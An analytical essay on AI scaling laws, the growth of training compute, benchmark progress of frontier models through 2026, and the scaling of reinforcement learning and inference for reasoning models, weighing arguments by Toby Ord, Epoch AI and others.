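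The irreducible loss, E, is another weak point, because measuring it directly would take a perfect model of language. Researchers infer it from how the curve flattens, but most of their runs are far from the flat part. The two Chinchilla fits use much the same data, yet their estimates of E differ by 0.13, which is most of the reduction in loss still available to Chinchilla according to the refit. E also depends on the text and how developers split it into tokens, so an estimate from one training collection doesn't carry over to another.

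Finally, the formula assumes that each token is new to the model, because Hoffmann's runs never repeated text. Halving the reducible loss takes about twelve times as much text on the original fit and seven times as much on the refit, but the stock of good text is limited. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. If a developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula's last term would not shrink, and even an infinitely large model could remove only about a third of Chinchilla's reducible loss on the original fit, or half on the refit.

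### What a lower loss means for ability

Even if the curve continues, whether more compute is worth paying for depends on what a model can do at a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues left that question open, but they suspected that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Forethought essay that the returns are remarkably poor. In Kaplan's results, compute had to grow a millionfold for the loss to fall from 6 to 3. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". He adds that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result without making the curve any less steep. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he says each further halving of the error would take a million times more compute.

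The arithmetic is right for the range that Kaplan's team tested, but it doesn't extend to the next halving, from 3 to 1.5. That would put the loss below both estimates of E, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different text. On the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute would be enough. Total loss is therefore a poor measure of what remains to be gained, since most of it is uncertainty that no model could remove. Kaplan's team suggested that the distance from the floor would be more meaningful. Measured that way, the compute required grows as roughly the sixth power of accuracy. That is still steep, so Ord's broader point about diminishing returns still holds.

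A seemingly negligible difference in loss can come with a clear difference in test results, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. The original formula gives losses of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%, and the refit gives a difference of only about 1%. Yet Chinchilla answered 32.4% of the MMLU questions wrong and Gopher 40.0%, so Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer errors. One pair of models cannot establish a rule, and a test of factual knowledge may favour Chinchilla, which was trained on more text.

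Ord accepts that value may scale better than loss. He notes that financial returns could rise quickly with quality, and that this would explain why companies keep paying. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a specific mechanism. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. It completes *H* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* gives

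*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model with 99% accuracy per step can finish tasks of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.5% accuracy it can manage 138 steps, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point between 99% and 99.9%, although the model can finish tasks ten times as long. When errors are rare, task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

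The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but larger models kept going for more turns. Even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not. A model that does notice and correct its mistakes, contrary to the third assumption, can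 finish longer tasks than the calculation predicts.

The formula also doesn't show how much compute it takes to improve *p*. If errors per step fall in proportion to the reducible loss, which nobody has shown, then with ten times the compute, the tasks a model can complete would be only 1.4 or 1.5 times as long. Doubling their length would take 49 to 90 times the compute. On that assumption, a small gain in accuracy does produce a useful gain in task length, as Sinha argues, but the returns to compute still diminish.

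Actual progress has been faster than this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models complete half the time had been doubling every seven months (cited by Sinha and colleagues). That is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. In his essay, Ord puts the growth of effective compute at about twelvefold a year, which under the same assumption would lengthen tasks only 1.5-fold. Either errors on practical tasks fall much faster than the reducible loss, or a good part of the progress came from changes that a pre-training law doesn't cover, such as training models with rewards and letting them reason for longer.

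## The largest training runs of 2024 to 2026, and the supply of compute

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger pre-training runs had begun to disappoint the companies paying for them. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied on social media that progress had hit a wall.

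### What "hitting a wall" could mean

People used the phrase for different complaints. Some meant that the loss had stopped falling along the predicted curve, and others that it was still falling as predicted but customers noticed too little improvement for the price. Sutskever was concerned about the supply of text. In a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, he argued that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet, and that the field had reached "peak data". If so, the term for limited text in the Chinchilla formula would stop shrinking. He expected pre-training in its familiar form to end, and named agents, synthetic data (text that models write) and inference compute as possible successors.

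Sutskever went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with very large computers. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. That is compatible with the scaling laws, since on either version of the Chinchilla formula, a hundred times the compute removes only a little over half of the reducible loss. Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view, because his company has far less compute than OpenAI or Google.

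### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, in February 2025. The model used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. OpenAI trained it across several clusters because no single cluster had enough chips, according to the company's system architect Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI charged customers 15 times as much per input token as for the earlier GPT-4o, and ten times as much per output token.

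A common measure of such models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. Globaia explains that Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is using results from models tested on several benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive, which can shift older scores by a few points.

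Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6. GPT-4.5 was the strongest model not trained to reason before answering, but OpenAI's o1, a smaller project that did use such training, had reached 142.7 two months earlier. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model from the previous autumn, and saw this as a disaster.

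None of this shows that returns to compute had fallen below the earlier trend. To test whether they had, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Meta's methods can't have changed much in that time, so differences between the models mostly reflect compute. Starting from GPT-4's results and applying the Llama trend to a tenfold increase in compute predicts roughly GPT-4.5's benchmark results, or slightly worse ones. This is decent evidence against a sudden stop, but it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had two more years to improve its data and methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Those improvements should have put GPT-4.5 clearly above a trend that reflects compute alone.

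OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The estimate is uncertain and covers only the final training run.

According to Epoch, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the training that follows it. New methods of training models to reason then made post-training far more effective, so a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million of pre-training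 and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and training data to do so while competitors were catching up.

GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about whether larger pre-training still works. OpenAI had found that post-training was cheaper to scale, but Epoch expected that advantage to be brief. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute and pre-training stays the same, the two are equal after eight months. From then on, tripling post-training compute means doubling total training compute. Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

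Many people nevertheless took GPT-5 as proof that progress had stalled. *GPT 5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* describes how policymakers in Washington decided the model was a failure, even though it led its class and OpenAI's usage rose after the release. On the Epoch index, GPT-5 scored more than 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, while GPT-4.5 had scored about 11 points higher than GPT-4, released nearly two years before it.

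Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a stronger example of the same point. A comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models from mid-2025, each took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. (If GPT-4.5 took ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4, the ratio would be about 70.) Yet they score 142.0 and 140.6 on the Epoch index, both above GPT-4.5. Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2, unlike DeepSeek's model, doesn't reason before answering. The uncertainty ranges of Kimi K2 and GPT-4.5 overlap, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of newer models, but even a tie would mean that better data and methods can make up for a very large amount of compute.

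### The record since GPT-5

Capabilities kept rising at a steady pace. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The best score rose 7.4 points in the six months between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 166. Measured from GPT-5, that is again about 15 points a year.

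| Model | Release | Index | Public information on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | Outside estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 | About ten times GPT-4's pre-training |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | No known estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | No known estimate |

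AI progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but that date is estimated from so few models that it could easily be off by a few months.

A single score also hides large differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks but was again weak at software engineering. High scores do not guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them,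 including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress in units that are easier to picture. It gives models tasks that people have also completed, mostly in software, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve for the chance *p* that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

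Here β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest in the collection. Suppose β is 1 and the collection contains twelve eight-hour tasks. A model with a 20-hour horizon should complete between eight and nine of them, and a model with a 60-hour horizon between ten and eleven. Luck can easily produce a difference of two tasks, even though one horizon is three times the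 other. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the collection, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

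Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 therefore took less improvement than the straight line on METR's chart suggests. Tenfold increases beyond 30 minutes are harder to achieve.

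The sharpest criticism concerns work outside tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle in practice with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. This result covers only five months at one company, but it fits METR's and Hong's findings about messier work.

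### Why the record does not show that larger pre-training caused the progress

There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their November models mainly by capability and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises faster output at a lower price. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the training summary in Anthropic's accompanying technical document has no meaningful changes from earlier ones. Continued progress could therefore have come with much larger pre-training runs or with runs no larger than GPT-4.5's.

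Some indirect evidence suggests that models have grown. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that Claude Fable 5 scored 7 points above the previous leader on a test of factual knowledge, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. Among open-weight models, accuracy on this test rises strongly with size, so Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. But better training data could also teach a model more facts. Prices are even weaker evidence of size. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens and GPT-4.5 cost $150, but cheaper chips, more efficient designs or lower profit margins could explain the difference even if Fable 5.2 is no smaller.

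The most detailed evidence on the causes of faster progress comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and about 80% of it by October 2026. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version of METR's findings.

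METR's conclusion applies only to the acceleration, not to progress as a whole. Suppose larger training runs supplied half of the earlier rate of improvement and still add the same number of points each year. They would then account for about a quarter of the new rate and none of the acceleration. Anthropic's AI research assistants also use compute, but it doesn't count as training compute. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration is clearest when the unreleased models are included. With public models alone, one could still argue that the pace was unchanged except for a single jump at Mythos.

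An author at Epoch AI observes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. To settle this, a developer would have to train models with the same recipe at two sizes and publish both results, much as chess programmers ran an old engine on newer hardware.

### How fast the supply of compute is growing

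Sutton assumes that compute will keep getting more plentiful. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year, but most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Some of the largest runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that were not clearly better than their rivals.

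Growth in compute comes from cheaper computation and from higher spending. Epoch has estimated that AI chips deliver about 30% more computation per dollar each year. Spending is growing faster. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before. Multiplying the two gives

1.77 × 1.3 ≈ 2.3,

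so the compute these companies can buy grows about 2.3-fold a year, less than half the fivefold growth of the largest training runs. After three years, fivefold growth gives 125 times the compute and 2.3-fold growth about 12 times.

This calculation is rough, because capital expenditure also pays for buildings, power equipment and ordinary cloud computing, and the share that goes to AI chips may be rising. But OpenAI's spending points to similar growth. Epoch estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.8. With 30% more computation per dollar, that is again about 2.3 times the compute.

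| Assumption | Growth in compute per year | Time to get ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend of the largest training runs | 5 times | 1.4 years |
| Spending grows 77% a year | 2.3 times | 2.8 years |
| Spending grows 30% a year | 1.7 times | 4.4 years |
| Spending stays constant | 1.3 times | 8.8 years |

### What could close the gap

The largest training run can grow faster than the total supply of compute if a developer gives it a larger share. There is room to do this, since most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If a developer raised the share of its largest run from 5% to 20%, that run would grow fourfold on top of the growth in supply. That would be enough for the largest run to grow fivefold a year for nearly two years while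 supply grew 2.3-fold a year. But the share cannot exceed 100%, and developers need experiments to find better methods.

Longer runs help in the same limited way. Training for six months instead of three doubles the compute once, but it delays the release and means the model is built with older methods. Developers can also use less precise numbers, which lets the same chip do more operations per second, until the loss of precision harms training. Better algorithms also raise effective compute without new chips, but they have no known comparable limit.

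### Power, memory and money

Electricity limits how many chips a developer can run. If chips do 40% more calculation per unit of energy each year, increasing compute fivefold annually requires about 3.6 times as much power each year. A training site that draws 100 megawatts would then need more than 4.5 gigawatts after three years, or the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. If compute grew 2.3-fold annually, the site would need about 440 megawatts. Training across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, spreads the demand over different parts of the grid without reducing the total.

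AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor to keep it supplied with data. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes years to build. If orders grow faster than production, part of the extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more compute. The 30% annual improvement in compute per dollar therefore depends partly on how fast companies increase their spending.

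Finance may be the tightest limit. If price-performance improves 30% a year, fivefold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow 3.8-fold each year. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost around $500 million to train. After five years of such growth, one training run would cost more than $400 billion. Even at the slower rate of 77% a year, the four companies' capital expenditure would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current US GDP. AI revenue would have to grow enormously to justify that spending.

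Developers might also choose to go slower. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

### Epoch's projection and Ord's slowdown

In 2024, Epoch examined power, chip production, data and the delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. If GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, the largest run would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year to reach that size by the end of 2030. At 2.3-fold growth, it would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, an eighth of the projected size but more than 100 times GPT-4.5's compute.

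Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards. This only partly conflicts with Epoch's projection, which covered what would be technically possible and depended on whether companies would invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Ord's forecast is about the pace of progress, which also depends on how much each further increase in compute improves models. Epoch's own analysis of GPT-5 gives a reason to expect some slowing, since reasoning training could grow quickly only while it was a small part of the budget. The index showed no slowdown through September 2026, but that is before the period Ord's forecast covers.

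## Reasoning models: gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Developers make one by training a pre-trained model further with reinforcement learning (RL). They can then use more compute in two more ways, by running the RL for longer or by letting the finished model write more reasoning for each question. The second adds to inference compute, the compute a trained model uses when it answers.

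### How the training works

Each training problem comes with a known answer or an automatic test. The model attempts each problem several times, often 16, and the attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program then scores only the final answers, not the reasoning that led to them, giving, for example, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares the reward *r* of each attempt with the average reward *m* of all attempts at the same problem, and changes the model's parameters so as to increase

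Σ (*r* − *m*) ln *p*,

where the sum runs over the attempts and *p* is the probability the model gives to writing that attempt. (The full version also rescales the differences and limits how far one update can move the model.) If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is −0.5. The correct attempts then count +1.5 each and the wrong ones −0.5 each. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Good training problems are therefore ones the current model solves some of the time.

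### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gained

OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports results on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest US high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without reasoning training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

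OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and one against thinking time. In both, accuracy rose steadily each time compute grew by the same factor. The gains were smaller outside mathematics, science and programming, and on some language tasks human raters did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o.

OpenAI kept its training method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in January 2025. DeepSeek first applied RL directly to its base model, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. It reported that the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to more than 70% on the AIME during RL, and reached about 87% with a majority vote over many attempts.

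R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team fixed this in the final model. They first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran RL, partly to keep its language consistent. Next they selected good outputs and trained on these and on material for other tasks, such as writing. A last round of RL made the model more helpful and less harmful. Since R1-Zero had learned to reason without human examples, DeepSeek put them back mainly to make the model pleasant to use.

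### Search and learning, with a new algorithm

Training a reasoning model combines search and learning, the two parts of Sutton's formula. The model searches by trying many solutions, and it learns when training reinforces those that worked. The loop resembles AlphaZero's, with an answer checker in place of the rules of chess. DeepSeek succeeded without the tree search that Go programs had relied on.

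Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random parameters, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human text. AlphaZero could also generate new games indefinitely, whereas somebody has to supply R1-Zero with problems that have checkable answers.

Reasoning training was also a real algorithmic advance, because RL made extra inference compute worthwhile. GPT-4o, without this training, solved only 13% of the AIME problems even when graded on its most common answer from 64 attempts. The RL also took relatively little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training.

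Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model from which it probably derives. With answers of the same length, reinforcement learning made a modest difference. A much larger gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which the older model could not have used productively. The contributions of training and longer answers therefore can't be fully separated, just as chess programs need both fast hardware and software that can use it.

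### The S-shaped curve of RL

Khatri's team, most of whom did the work at Meta, tried to find a scaling law for RL like the one pre-training already had. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems from a set of about 53,000. They held back 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured the model's pass rate (the share of attempts that were correct) on them. In a typical run, 64 chips generated attempts and 16 trained the model on them.

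The pass rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve in compute *C*:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling that the model approaches. *C*_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. A power law of the kind used for pre-training, fitted to the same points, predicted that the model would eventually reach a 100% pass rate, when the actual rate was levelling off near 65%.

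The fitted values for that run imply that the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after the full 100,000.

The table compares that run with three others. The last column follows from the published values of *B* and *C*_mid.

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 2,500 | 8,000 |
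| Larger batches (2,048 attempts per update instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,900 | 39,700 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,300 | 36,000 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71% | 4,200 | 16,100 |

Larger batches and longer answers slowed training but raised the performance it could eventually reach. A team that compared methods after 3,000 GPU-hours would have rejected both. Khatri and colleagues present this finding, a clear case of a scale-dependent improvement, under the heading "Embracing the Bitter Lesson". The larger model is the best option in the table because it surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Pre-training therefore still matters, since a stronger base model gains more from RL.

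The team also changed the ceiling by adjusting numerical precision and the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes, in tests on an early version of the recipe. The software that writes the attempts and the software that trains on them computed slightly different probabilities. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so the apparent limit of the method was partly due to rounding error. Other choices mostly changed the speed, including how to average the loss over attempts, how to rescale rewards, and whether to keep the chips busy by letting them write new attempts during updates.

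This division into ceiling and speed is less firm than it sounds, because the same choice can raise the ceiling of a weak recipe but only speed up a good one. When the team started from the finished recipe, ScaleRL, and undid one choice at a time, all the variants reached about the same ceiling, including the one with the older loss function and the one with lower precision.

The 65% ceiling also comes from one model trained repeatedly on one set of problems, so it is not a limit on RL in general. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that most RL runs stop long before the plateau, and that in this earlier range a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits as well as an S-curve. The paper's forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. A developer who sees steady gains may therefore be in the middle of an S-curve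 without knowing where it levels off.

### Ord's case that the gains are rented

Ord thinks reinforcement learning (RL) scales poorly, starting from two charts OpenAI published for o1. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy on the AIME math exam from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

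His other evidence supports the same conclusion. The training curve for o3, o1's successor, rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. On another chart, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, after roughly ten times as much RL. The 10,000 figure is rounded, though. At the slopes he reads off the two training charts, a sixty-point gain would take between 4,000 and 8,000 times the compute.

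Developers could make such increases only while RL used a small share of training compute. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% adds only 9% to total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning after GPT-5 from RL increases that add little to total compute, and little improvement after that.

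That would leave inference as the remaining source of gains. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers. But if a result depends on 30 times as many tokens, someone pays for those tokens every time a model produces it, and much of the progress is of this kind. Ord argues that longer thinking gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

He also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to give a boost like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This estimate is the weakest part of his argument because it combines his own rule with older estimates of how training compute trades off against inference compute, one of which comes from board games.

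### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely from longer answers, and that extra thinking is often the cheaper way to solve a task the model can already solve. It disputes both the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the cost lasts.

The figure of 10,000 rests on slopes from a few points on one company's charts, and better algorithms can change such slopes. In Khatri's experiments, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. On Ord's numbers, doubling the slope for RL would close the gap with inference. Khatri's experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI achieved anything similar, but they do show that the figure isn't fixed. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to save compute on RL while RL was a small part of the budget.

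The steady rise in capabilities since GPT-5 can't settle this point, because the leading developers don't publish how much RL they used.

Epoch AI argues that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Developers train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation), teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better software and chips.

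Its example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 did it with about 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to a fall of 3^(12/8), or about 5.2-fold, in a year. If reasoning made a task 30 times as expensive as a short answer used to be, the price would return to the old level in about two years at that rate.

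The fall may slow. Epoch AI concedes that distilled models seem more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, and that very small models may never handle long tasks.

### Does a fixed result keep getting cheaper?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) provide the most careful support for Epoch's figure in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token offered between April 2024 and November 2025. Counting tokens matters for reasoning models because their answers can be long even when each token is cheap. They estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

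| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.2 times |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models |

The last column is an attempt to isolate the effect of better algorithms. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. After adjusting for cheaper chips, the price still falls about threefold a year. That decline includes every gain that doesn't come from hardware, such as better data and distillation, so some of it depends on larger models that developers had already trained. The estimate also varies with the choice of models. With all open-weight models instead of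 only the best-value ones, the estimate for GPQA Diamond shows no clear decline. For software repairs, the interval includes a rise in price.

Gundlach and colleagues also found, in support of Ord, that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. When they held cost constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast, though doing so made much less difference on the other two benchmarks. Ord is right about customers who always want the best result, but Epoch AI is also right that customers can get last year's result for less.

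It is unclear whether prices per task continued to fall in 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplies each model's posted price by the output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. From April 2025, its quality-adjusted index rises by 0.31 a year, with an interval from −0.61 to +1.45. If these are natural logarithms, as they appear to be, the yearly change could be anything from a fall of almost half to a fourfold rise. A decline would show in the models that offered the best value, but the data cover only 14 of the 87 such models in the period. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one.

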